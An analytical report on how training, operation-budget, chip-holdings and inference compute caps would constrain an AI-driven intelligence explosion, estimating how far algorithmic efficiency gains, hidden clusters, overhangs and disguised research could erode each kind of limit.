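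The estimates for other factors rest on much weaker evidence. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why a better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson replied that the estimates came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess, and conceded that the analysis probably understated the uncertainty. Davidson still thinks the range is somewhat informative. A gain of ten orders of magnitude would be more than many technologies have achieved in their whole history, and comparable to the gains in computing hardware.

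*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) had earlier estimated that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, with 5 to match human learning and 4 to 12 beyond it. It separately estimated that chips could become about a million times more energy-efficient before reaching a physical limit on ordinary computing, and that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold on solar energy captured on Earth. Only the software figure matters under a cap. That figure isn't independent support for the later estimate, because both rely on Davidson's work on the gains beyond human learning. The earlier estimate is higher mainly because it starts from a model that takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train and includes more of the top of the range.

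### What a fixed cap would still allow

Suppose a government sets a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on every training run, a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If researchers then made training a thousand times as efficient, a run at the limit would match a 10²⁹ FLOP run with today's algorithms, which is 200 times Grok 4's training compute.

If algorithms can improve by six orders of magnitude from today's level, the company eventually reaches an effective compute of 10³² FLOP. If they can improve by 16 orders, it reaches 10⁴² FLOP. A cap ten times lower would reduce both figures by one order of magnitude. Uncertainty about how far algorithms can improve therefore affects the end point far more than the exact level of the cap does.

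The company would use some of that room for improvement just to develop an AI that can take over research. If today's algorithms need 10²⁸ FLOP to produce one, the company must first make them a hundred times more efficient, which leaves 4 to 14 orders of magnitude of possible improvement.

Developers could also use their gains to train an equally capable model with less compute. If the gains reached 11 orders of magnitude, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, someone could train an automated AI researcher with 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in under two minutes. Davidson and Houlden don't expect a reduction anywhere near that large. They think the compute needed for a given ability could stop shrinking much sooner, because any useful training takes some minimum amount of compute. A low enough cap might therefore permanently prevent developers from reaching a particular ability,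 even though we can infer little from a moderate cap about how capable the best permitted model could become.

### Whether the brain is a fair yardstick

If the brain estimate is right, the example's cap of 10²⁶ FLOP allows a hundred human lifetimes of learning. Eight H100s at peak speed would take about four years to perform one lifetime's worth of computation. But developers may never find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as the brain.

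People learn from much less data than AI does. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) objects that such estimates compare a person who has a great deal of prior knowledge with a network that starts with none. It cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed the visual cues that show players of a simple computer game what the objects are and what they do. People finished the original game in under 2 minutes but needed more than 20 without the cues.

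Some of that prior knowledge comes from evolution, and the 10²⁴ FLOP figure doesn't include the computation evolution needed to produce it. Patel doubts that evolution did the equivalent of training a large model, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and leading models take up terabytes. Evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, while most of the learning happens within each lifetime. Patel adds that even after general training, AI still needs far more examples than an educated person to learn another skill. This seems a good answer to the claim that human efficiency is an illusion. But if evolution found those settings through an enormous search, AI researchers might need a lot of compute to find equivalents, even if using them afterwards takes little.

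Algorithms that learn from less data also don't necessarily use less compute, which is all that a cap limits. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most known ways of closing the data gap take more computation per example. For instance, a model might practise inside a learned simulation of the world, replay old experience, or generate variations on the documents it has. One exception is an experiment in which brief training on patterns from simple artificial systems made a model's later language training 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. But the essay predicts that such easy gains will run out, and concludes that better algorithms are unlikely to make limits on training compute irrelevant.

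Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, holds nearly the opposite view. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could be enough to train human-level AI from scratch, in which case almost no enforceable cap would prevent it. The essay considers it unlikely that even a thousand times as much compute would be enough. Byrnes replied that his guess rests mainly on how much computation the brain seems to do, and only secondarily on how little data the brain needs. Nobody has built a learning algorithm that would settle the matter. A fixed cap can be a permanent barrier only if Byrnes's estimate is too low by several orders of magnitude.

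Patel's argument also weakens the largest factor in Davidson and Houlden's table, which is how much the brain would gain from more data. Under the Chinchilla laws, even an infinitely large network would still need about a tenth as much data as an efficiently sized one to perform equally well. People need thousands to millions of times less data, so the brain doesn't seem to follow those laws, and we can't safely use them to calculate this gain. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may scale quite differently. Without this factor, the listed gains beyond human learning still come to 3 to 9 orders of magnitude.

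### Whether separate gains add up

Multiplying a list of gains is valid only if each one works just as well after the others are in place. When Gundlach and colleagues combined their changes in small models, they lost about a third of the expected orders of magnitude of improvement. The same proportional loss would reduce Davidson and Houlden's 14 orders of magnitude to a little over 9, close to the 10 they chose. The match may be a coincidence, because the two lists have little in common, but some reduction was clearly sensible.

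Past progress is also a poor guide to how much room remains. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of modern transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. A long run of gains over an old algorithm can therefore coincide with no further improvement over current ones. Forethought likewise treats algorithms whose gains depend on scale as weak evidence against using past progress to project the amount of future progress.

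If future advances are scale-dependent too, the limit depends on scale, and a company under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP has less room for improvement than one that can use 10³⁰. Davidson and Houlden apply one range to all scales, which is probably too simple.

### Data and feedback from the world

A run of 10²⁹ FLOP with today's algorithms may not be possible, for lack of data. It would take nearly 600 trillion tokens, assuming the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter and the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each token. The largest training sets for open models have about 40 trillion. To get the thousandfold gain in the example, researchers would need algorithms that make better use of data as well as compute, or a way to produce good data.

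Better data may account for most measured software progress, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering human writing and paying experts for examples, and it can't continue in the same way once AI has learned what the best experts know. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this level the *human-quality ceiling*. To go beyond it, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or attempting hard problems whose answers a program can check.

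AI would also have little training data about its own discoveries. Current models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such literature will exist, and a few write-ups won't be enough for models that need many examples to learn. Forethought expects companies to overcome both problems with generated data and better learning methods, and would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

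That conclusion is fairly convincing for AI research, where a company can run code and see whether it works. But generating and checking better data takes compute, so a cap could prolong the data shortage. Forethought's argument that the loop would still accelerate also assumes that each step is about equally difficult, which nobody has tested at levels far above human ability.

For work outside the data centre, AI also needs experience of the world. Forethought calculates that if a thousand people in each occupation recorded their work, AI could have over 300 years of experience of every job within four months. This would be enough only if AI could already learn roughly as efficiently as people, and companies might refuse to share what makes them competitive. A lack of such experience could delay AI's use across the economy without doing much to stop it improving at AI research.

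### Training models and running them

The efficiency limit for running a trained model differs from the limit for training one. In an appendix on algorithmic improvement and AI labour, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, a tenth of Davidson and Houlden's figure. By that estimate, one H100 could run ten human-level AI workers if they used compute as efficiently as the brain. Greenblatt thinks AI could be between 100 and 10 million times as efficient as the brain at coding and engineering, partly because the brain devotes so much of its capacity to the senses. If AI were 10,000 times as efficient, one H100 could run 100,000 workers, and a fleet the size of OpenAI's could run 170 billion.

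Greenblatt's range for the efficiency of running a model is 2 to 7 orders of magnitude above the brain, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 for training. The ceiling is lower partly because shrinking a model reduces the compute needed for training more than the compute needed to run it. If researchers can make a model half the size without making it worse, each token takes half as much compute to process, both in training and afterwards. By the Chinchilla rule, the smaller model also needs half as many training tokens, so training takes a quarter as much compute. Other improvements help training and running equally. Davidson and Houlden therefore expect a fourfold gain in training efficiency to make running a model two to four times as efficient. Greenblatt is less sure of the relationship and guesses that the compute needed to run a model may be somewhat easier to reduce.

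The recent fall in running costs may also depend on progress in larger models. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes the fall mostly to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a stronger one. If a cap kept the strongest models from improving, the small ones would eventually catch up, and distillation could improve them little further. By then, the small models might be able to run on a consumer graphics card, even if nobody could have trained them on one.

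## Limits on single training runs and limits on total chips

How far a company can take these improvements depends on what a cap limits. A government could limit the compute used in each training run, the number of computing operations a company performs in a year, or the number of chips it may have.

### Thresholds in current law

The compute figures in today's laws are per-run thresholds that determine which developers have extra duties, not caps. The European Commission's *Article 51* states that EU law presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model that took less. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. *The EU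 can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of how they assess the risks of using models internally. This last requirement matters for automated research because a company could run AI researchers for months without releasing them.

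The EU and California compute thresholds do not cap the size of a training run. Grok 4 is 50 times over the EU threshold and 5 times over California's, and its developer could train a model a thousand times larger without violating either. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. The Commission is reviewing that threshold.

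These laws also leave gaps that would matter more if the thresholds became caps. Regulators rely on the compute figures that developers report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical check on them in any jurisdiction it covers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold creates a duty based on inference compute. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, came closer to regulating hardware by requiring reports from cloud companies that hosted clusters with fast networking and more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

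### Making the threshold a ceiling

People have proposed turning such thresholds into prohibitions since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight later proposals for international agreements, four of which name a figure. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, and Miotti and colleagues propose the loosest ceilings on training. The proposal from Al Ramiah and colleagues falls in between.

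| Proposal | Largest legal training run | Compared with Grok 4 | Limit on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1/500 | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1/50 | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 times | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 times | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |

A cap on the size of single training runs leaves research almost unrestricted. Suppose a company has a million H100s, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and uses them at 40% of that speed, for a total of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the company could complete a run of the maximum size every seven hours, or about 1,260 a year. In the same seven hours, it could instead run 10,000 experiments the size of GPT-2's training run. The most compute-intensive of the 2024 innovations in Barnett's sample would take this company 16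 minutes.

A cap on single training runs might even speed up the search for better algorithms. In the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis, progress depends on the number of experiments run at close to the scale of the largest model. If that is right, cutting the largest model's training compute from Grok 4's level to 10²⁵ FLOP would let the same chips run 50 times as many of these experiments.

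A per-run ceiling works mainly by keeping models small. It does little to limit the number of experiments or AI researchers, which is why Scher and colleagues would also ban research on more capable general AI.

The ceiling also comes too late if a company has already trained a model that can automate research. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. Restraining such a model would require limits on running it, which are much harder to enforce than limits on training.

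#### What counts as one run

A ceiling needs a rule against splitting a large run into smaller ones. Aguirre would count all the compute that contributes directly to a model. For a fine-tuned model, that includes the compute used for the original training, for the fine-tuning and for preparing the fine-tuning data. For a distilled model, it includes the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. A company therefore couldn't train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, distil it into a small one and declare only the compute used for distillation.

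Even this broad count leaves out experiments. A company could spend 10²⁸ FLOP finding the best possible algorithm and then use it in a run that complies with a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting experiments would be hard without turning the ceiling into a different kind of cap, since every experiment a company has run arguably contributed to its latest model.

To check compliance, inspectors have to tell training from inference, trace connections between runs, and perhaps rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Scher and colleagues propose moving every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an unmonitored cluster of that size couldn't easily break the ceiling alone. Someone could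 try to train one model across many such clusters, and Barnett notes that leading AI companies still publish research on how to do this efficiently.

### Operation budgets and holdings caps

A budget of operations per period limits everything a company computes in a period such as a year, however it divides the work. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes one version, meant to reward efficiency and save energy, in which each company receives a yearly allowance of operations and can sell what it doesn't use. Trading would weaken the budget as a restraint on an intelligence explosion, because the company closest to automating research could buy everyone else's allowances. Letting companies save allowances for later years would be worse, because one of them could build up enough for a sudden burst of computing.

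A holdings cap instead limits the hardware a company may own or rent. It has to count performance rather than chips, or the company would replace its H100s with something faster.

The holdings cap would limit the company with a million H100s to 80,000 of them. At 40% of peak speed, 80,000 H100s perform about 10²⁷ operations a year, the same amount the budget allows.

| Limit | Total operations in a year | Largest possible run | Shortest time for that run |
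|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP per run | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP per year | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ FLOP | 29 days |
| 80,000 H100s | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 year |

The budget and the holdings cap both cut the company's total compute by about 92%, so both restrict experiments and AI researchers as well as training. But under the budget the company still has all its chips, so it could use the whole year's allowance in a month. That might be long enough for a fast software loop to go through several doublings. A monthly budget would prevent most of this. A holdings cap prevents it because the company can't save unused chip time for later.

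Neither limit stops a company from moving compute from customers to research, so some people want separate limits on particular uses. Both limits also allow one very large training run if the company is willing to give up all other uses of its compute. The proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues combine a ceiling on training with a limit on processing speed. A speed limit works as a limit on total chips only if it covers all of a company's hardware. If it applied to each cluster separately, the company could build more clusters.

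Enforcing a compute budget requires measuring total computation. Aguirre suggests that whoever has custody of the chips should report this total to a government agency. This is less intrusive than checking single training runs, because inspectors don't have to know what a computation was for. But they do have to agree on what counts as an operation, because chips perform many more operations per second when they use less precise numbers. A company could do more useful work within the same budget by changing its number format, or a regulator could accidentally penalise it for doing so.

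#### Finding the chips

A holdings cap requires inspectors to count chips, but not to see what runs on them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task of bringing all large clusters under control into three parts: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They consider tracking new chips manageable for now, because production depends on a handful of companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, only three companies make the memory those chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

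Hidden chips are the hardest part of enforcing a limit on total chips. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment. At 1,000, the cooling looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if its owner is trying to hide it. The lower limit of 10,000 comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

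A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would undermine a limit on single training runs far more than a loose limit on total chips. A company could use it to break a training-run limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, or one of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Under a cap of 80,000 H100s on total holdings, the same cluster would add only an eighth to the company's legal compute. A strict holdings cap would lose this advantage, because at a cap of 10,000 chips the hidden cluster would double the company's compute.

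### Who gains as algorithms improve

Under any of these caps, better algorithms help large and small developers in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model with a given capability, because it takes less compute. The *performance effect* is that anyone who spends the same amount as before gets a better model.

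Without a cap, the two effects together keep large developers ahead. A capability appears first at the companies that spend the most. A few years later, smaller companies can reproduce it, and eventually so can individuals, but by then the largest companies have built something better. Small developers do catch up on tasks that AI already does about as well as anyone needs, such as reading handwritten digits, because further improvement is worth little.

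A per-run ceiling has a similar levelling effect. Suppose company A has enough compute for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, company B for 10²⁵ and a university for 10²³. All three use the same algorithms, and some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The table shows the effective compute of the best model each can train, with and without a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | A, no ceiling | A, with ceiling | B, either way | University, either way |
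|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²³ |
| 10-fold | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| 1,000-fold | 10³⁰ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ |

Company A could already train a model with the dangerous capability if there were no ceiling. The ceiling prevents anyone from doing so until algorithms become ten times as efficient, which would take about 15 months if efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months. A and B can then both train such a model. The ceiling delays the capability by more than a year, but it also removes A's lead over B. The university reaches the capability at the same time either way, because the ceiling never affected it.

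Pilz and colleagues hope that the leading companies can use their better models to defend against misuse of weaker ones. A ceiling removes much of that advantage, although a company with more chips could still run more copies. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* also warns that the leading companies would lose their lead if training compute were capped. In practice, A would probably keep some of its lead. The example assumes that everyone learns of new algorithms at the same time, but A has the chips to run more experiments and no obligation to publish the results. A holdings cap would take away that advantage in chips too.

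Under a cap measured in operations, cheaper chips can't help A, which is already at the cap, but they let more developers reach it. Better algorithms improve what every developer can do within the cap, so they produce both the access effect and the performance effect.

### What happens when a cap ends

If company A still has its million H100s when a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP per training run ends, it can start a 10²⁷ FLOP run that day and finish in a month, a hundredfold increase in training compute. At its recent pace, software progress would take two and a half years to have the same effect, and scale-dependent algorithms could make the real jump larger. People call this unused potential an *overhang*. AI Impacts suggests measuring it by how many orders of magnitude a company could add to its training compute if the rules allowed.

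Unbuilt chips create no such potential. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) provides a simple model that shows the difference, although the paper uses it mainly to study how much time a pause could give to safety research. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, and a company's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at practically everything. These numbers are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements.

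Suppose the company stops capability research for a year at the start of this period but keeps adding chips, so that it ends the pause with four times as much compute. Gan shows that it could then repeat the original 18 months of progress with an eighth of its compute going to capability research, instead of half, and use the difference for safety. But if it went back to using half, research would be twice as fast as at the same stage without a pause. By Gan's equations, the company would then need only about 11 months and would finish about 5 months later than if it had never paused. If nobody built new chips during the pause and growth then resumed at the old rate, the company would again need 18 months and would finish a full year late. In this model, the chips added during the pause eliminate more than half of the delay.

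#### When the jump would be large

According to AI Impacts, a large jump requires two things besides unused chips. First, the cap has to end suddenly, or companies have to find a way around it. Second, companies have to be able to catch up to where they would have been without the cap, rather than just resume progress at the old rate.

If a cap were lifted, companies would be unlikely to catch up fully to where they would have been without it. A company learns from each run how to do a larger one, so going straight from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP would probably waste some compute. The cap would also have held back revenue, investment, recruitment and the collection of data from users of better models. But AI researchers could have spent the whole period planning the next run in detail and testing every part of it at the permitted scale. A limit on single runs leaves them plenty of compute for these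 tests, so it seems more likely to end in a large jump than a compute budget that also limits their experiments.

A holdings cap doesn't by itself prevent an overhang. If the cap applies to AI companies but factories keep producing chips, those chips go to cloud providers, other industries or other countries, and an AI company could rent them as soon as the cap ended. To keep the potential jump in compute small, governments would also have to limit production. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, include caps on chip production.

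Existing chips also make it easier to break an agreement while it is still in force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with large data centres might build dangerous AI quickly after leaving the agreement, before others could stop it. If governments had dismantled both the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues still chose to let the chips exist so that people could keep using today's AI. They hope that monitoring and the threat of enforcement will be enough. This seems reasonable if governments can respond within weeks, but dangerous if they need a year to agree on what has happened.

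A government could reduce the jump by lifting the cap gradually. If it doubled the ceiling every three months, the hundredfold increase would take 20 months instead of one. But this works only if the government controls how the cap ends. A court could strike down the law, or politicians could repeal it within days of hearing about a rival's breakthrough. Only a shortage of chips would then slow the companies down.

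## Limits on the compute that runs AI researchers

A cap on training compute doesn't restrict models that a company has already trained, and the company could use those models to do AI research. Each copy uses inference compute for as long as it runs, so some people would cap that compute too.

### How many researchers the chips can run

Suppose a company runs its AI researchers on 100,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed, which gives it 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Its model uses a trillion parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter, so a token takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP. The chips can therefore produce 20 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model produces 50 tokens a second, the company can run 400,000 copies at once:

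4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹² × 50) = 400,000

If better algorithms then cut the compute per token tenfold, the same chips can run 4 million copies without exceeding a cap of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The company could instead keep 400,000 copies and have each produce ten times as many tokens, for example by trying several approaches to a problem before choosing one.

A copy can also work around the clock. At 50 tokens a second it produces 4.3 million tokens a day, and Chan and colleagues equated about 500,000 tokens with a researcher's working day. By that measure, 400,000 copies do about 3.5 million days' work every day. The example probably overestimates the output, because chips that generate text often have to wait for data from memory and may not reach 40% of their peak speed.

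Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, did a similar calculation for the AI chips that factories could produce from 2025 to 2027. Running day and night on those chips, agents based on the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. Switching models would therefore multiply the workforce by 11 to 57 without new hardware, although the DeepSeek agents may be worse at the job.

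Companies already use inference compute to run AI agents that do research work. Emberson values the work that coding agents do for OpenAI's researchers at the prices customers pay (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Use can't keep doubling roughly every month for long without taking chips from customers or experiments.

### Dividing chips between researchers and experiments

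A company with fixed research compute has to divide it between running AI researchers and running their experiments. (Training runs need a share too, but they don't change the reasoning.) The split is best when an extra chip would add the same amount of progress in either use.

Under the Cobb-Douglas rule, the best share of chips for each input equals its exponent. With Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, the company should give 55% of its chips to AI researchers and 45% to experiments, however many chips it has and however efficient its models are. If it gave 90% to the AI researchers, progress would be a third slower.

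The best split of chips between running AI researchers and running experiments changes as each researcher needs less compute. If labour and compute are complements, the company soon has more researchers than its experiments can occupy, so it moves chips to experiments. If they are substitutes, the company has reason to run even more researchers, so it moves chips from experiments to researchers.

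This affects how much a cap on inference can do. In the table, labour and compute have equal weight, so the company starts by dividing its chips evenly between AI researchers and experiments. The cap then cuts the researchers' chips to a tenth of their initial share, and the company uses the freed chips for experiments. Later, each researcher needs only a thousandth as much compute to run, while experiments need as much as before.

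| ρ | Best share for AI researchers after the thousandfold gain, without a cap | Pace under the cap at the start, relative to no cap | Pace under the cap after the gain, relative to no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (complements) | 24% | 35% | 76% |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| 0.2 (substitutes) | 85% | 54% | 17% |

The cap matters more and more if labour and compute are substitutes, and less and less if they are complements, because experiments would then have limited the company anyway. An inference cap therefore slows the loop most when a shortage of experiments restrains it least, but it does not stop the loop. Even at ρ = 0.2, the capped company ends up progressing 20 times as fast as it did before the cap and the efficiency gain.

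If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, as Davidson argues they might, the best split of compute between the two stays the same, and so does the cap's proportional effect. Limits on parallel work could weaken the cap further, since a company loses nothing by giving up AI researchers it couldn't coordinate.

The table also doesn't account for duplicated work. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading US company with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival might do research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because research doesn't divide perfectly among more researchers and experiments. That is close to λ = 0.5, where a tenfold cut in compute slows research about threefold, rather than tenfold as the table's formula implies. The effect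 of an inference cap is probably also smaller than the table suggests.

### Why limit inference at all

A cap on inference affects the AI workforce a company already has, whereas a cap on training affects its next model. In Ord's equation, AI labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, so an inference cap reduces labour by directly reducing compute. The cap takes effect as soon as the company has to switch off copies.

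It also covers finished models, including copies that Barnett warned nobody can prove have been deleted. In the example above, one H100 runs four copies, so a group that stole the model and had 1,000 H100s could run 4,000 copies without breaking any training limit.

Developers can often get better answers by letting a model produce more tokens before it responds, so a company under a cap on training compute could make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. A cap on inference compute also limits this.

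In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting training compute to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and limiting how fast a system can compute while running to keep it from operating too quickly. The speed limit would initially be 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and companies would have to report the compute of any model that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Aguirre would build enforcement into the chips. A chip could require a licence for a certain amount of inference and stop working when the licence ran out, so whoever issued the licences could switch a model off by not renewing them. Each chip could also have a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster.

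At these levels, the limit would do little to restrain automated research. Each copy in the example uses 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so 10²⁰ FLOP/s is enough for a million copies. If the limit counts the chips' peak speed and the chips reach 40% of it, that falls to 400,000. Even the reporting threshold allows 10,000 copies, more than the number of human researchers at a leading company. The limit also applies separately to each AI system (connected neural networks and other software), so a company could run several systems and have its staff pass results between them.

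Aguirre mainly aims to prevent runaway superintelligence, and he acknowledges that a compute limit probably won't prevent powerful general AI unless the limit is quite low. To hold the example company to 1,000 AI researchers, a government would have to limit their inference to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousandth of Aguirre's figure. About 250 H100s can supply that much compute.

### Customers use the same chips

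A limit that low can't apply to all of a company's inference, because it would also shut down nearly all of its services. A looser limit on total inference might not reduce research. Suppose the company has a million H100s and uses 800,000 to serve customers and 100,000 to run its 400,000 AI researchers. If a cap halves its inference, the company can make the whole cut in the compute that serves customers and keep all its AI researchers running.

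Losing customers would cost a company money that it normally needs to buy more chips, so it has some reason to split the cut in compute between research and customers. But if a holdings cap already prevents it from buying chips, extra revenue is worth less, and a company that expects to automate research soon may decide that the lost sales don't matter.

Customers may be short of compute even without a cap. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a shortage is probably near, especially for agents that work through long documents and tasks. Everyday users would then move to smaller models, but efficiency is improving so fast that those models should soon match today's best. This is a fair reply to the worry that a cap would deprive the public of AI, but the same improvements would also let a capped amount of compute run more AI researchers.

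The more promising reply is to limit only the inference used for research. Parrack similarly defines pacing as running research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. He argues that the US could accept slower research because its advantage over China is mostly in compute. A government could also guarantee customers a minimum share of a company's compute, or restrict which models may do research.

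### Telling research from other work

A rule that exempts customers needs a way to identify AI research. A coding agent that repairs a customer's database and one that improves a company's training code both read files, write programs and run tests. Aguirre thinks inspectors may need only usage data from the chips. That data is enough to enforce a limit on total speed, but it can't show whether an agent was doing AI research.

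A company could also disguise research as training or customer use. Training already involves inference, since models generate attempts during reinforcement learning and write training data for their successors. If a cap counts only inference outside training runs, the company could move some of its AI researchers' work into a run. It could also pay an outside firm to do the research and count that firm as a customer.

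Inspectors may not need to classify every token, however. The leading companies already track how their own staff use AI. OpenAI counts agent-workdays, and METR has examined Anthropic's internal data on AI use. The work of 400,000 AI researchers would also leave records in code and experiment logs, because it has to reach the people or systems that decide what to test and train. An auditor who could read those records could probably find a hidden workforce of that size, even if it were spread across several accounts.

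A few hundred hidden AI researchers would be much harder to find, because they would need only about 100 H100s, too few to stand out in a large company's accounts. The rule would therefore be easier to enforce if it allowed a modest number of AI researchers than if it banned them. An auditor would also need cooperation from whoever is being audited, and a rival government running a secret project has no reason to cooperate.

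### Cheaper inference erodes the cap

The hardest problem for an inference cap is that a fixed number of operations can do more work each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

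If the compute needed for a researcher's work fell as quickly as AI prices, a cap that now allows 400,000 AI researchers would allow 5.2 million a year later. But cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce prices, and neither lets a company run more copies within a cap on operations. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the number of tokens a dollar buys, at equal performance, doubled about every 3.6 months. It considers that pace too fast for software alone, and estimates that software doubles the number of copies a fixed amount of compute can run about every six months, or fourfold a year.

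Other ways of measuring the price give much smaller changes. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compiled about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,000 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes that estimate by 0.49 log points. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

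The table applies each rate to the example, as if the operations needed for a researcher's work fell at the same rate.

| Measure | Fall in a year | AI researchers allowed a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 5.2 million |
| Software efficiency (Forethought) | 4-fold | 1.6 million |
| Posted prices adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | 830,000 |
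| Price per completed task (Zhu) | none | 400,000 |

Forethought's figure is the most useful of these for judging a cap, since it is meant to isolate the effect of software. A cap might still fail even though the price per task has stayed constant. Buyers may have chosen models that reason for longer because the answers were better, and a company short of compute could choose a cheaper model for routine work. Roodman and Bye's figures already include the tokens a model uses to answer each question, and still show a steep fall.

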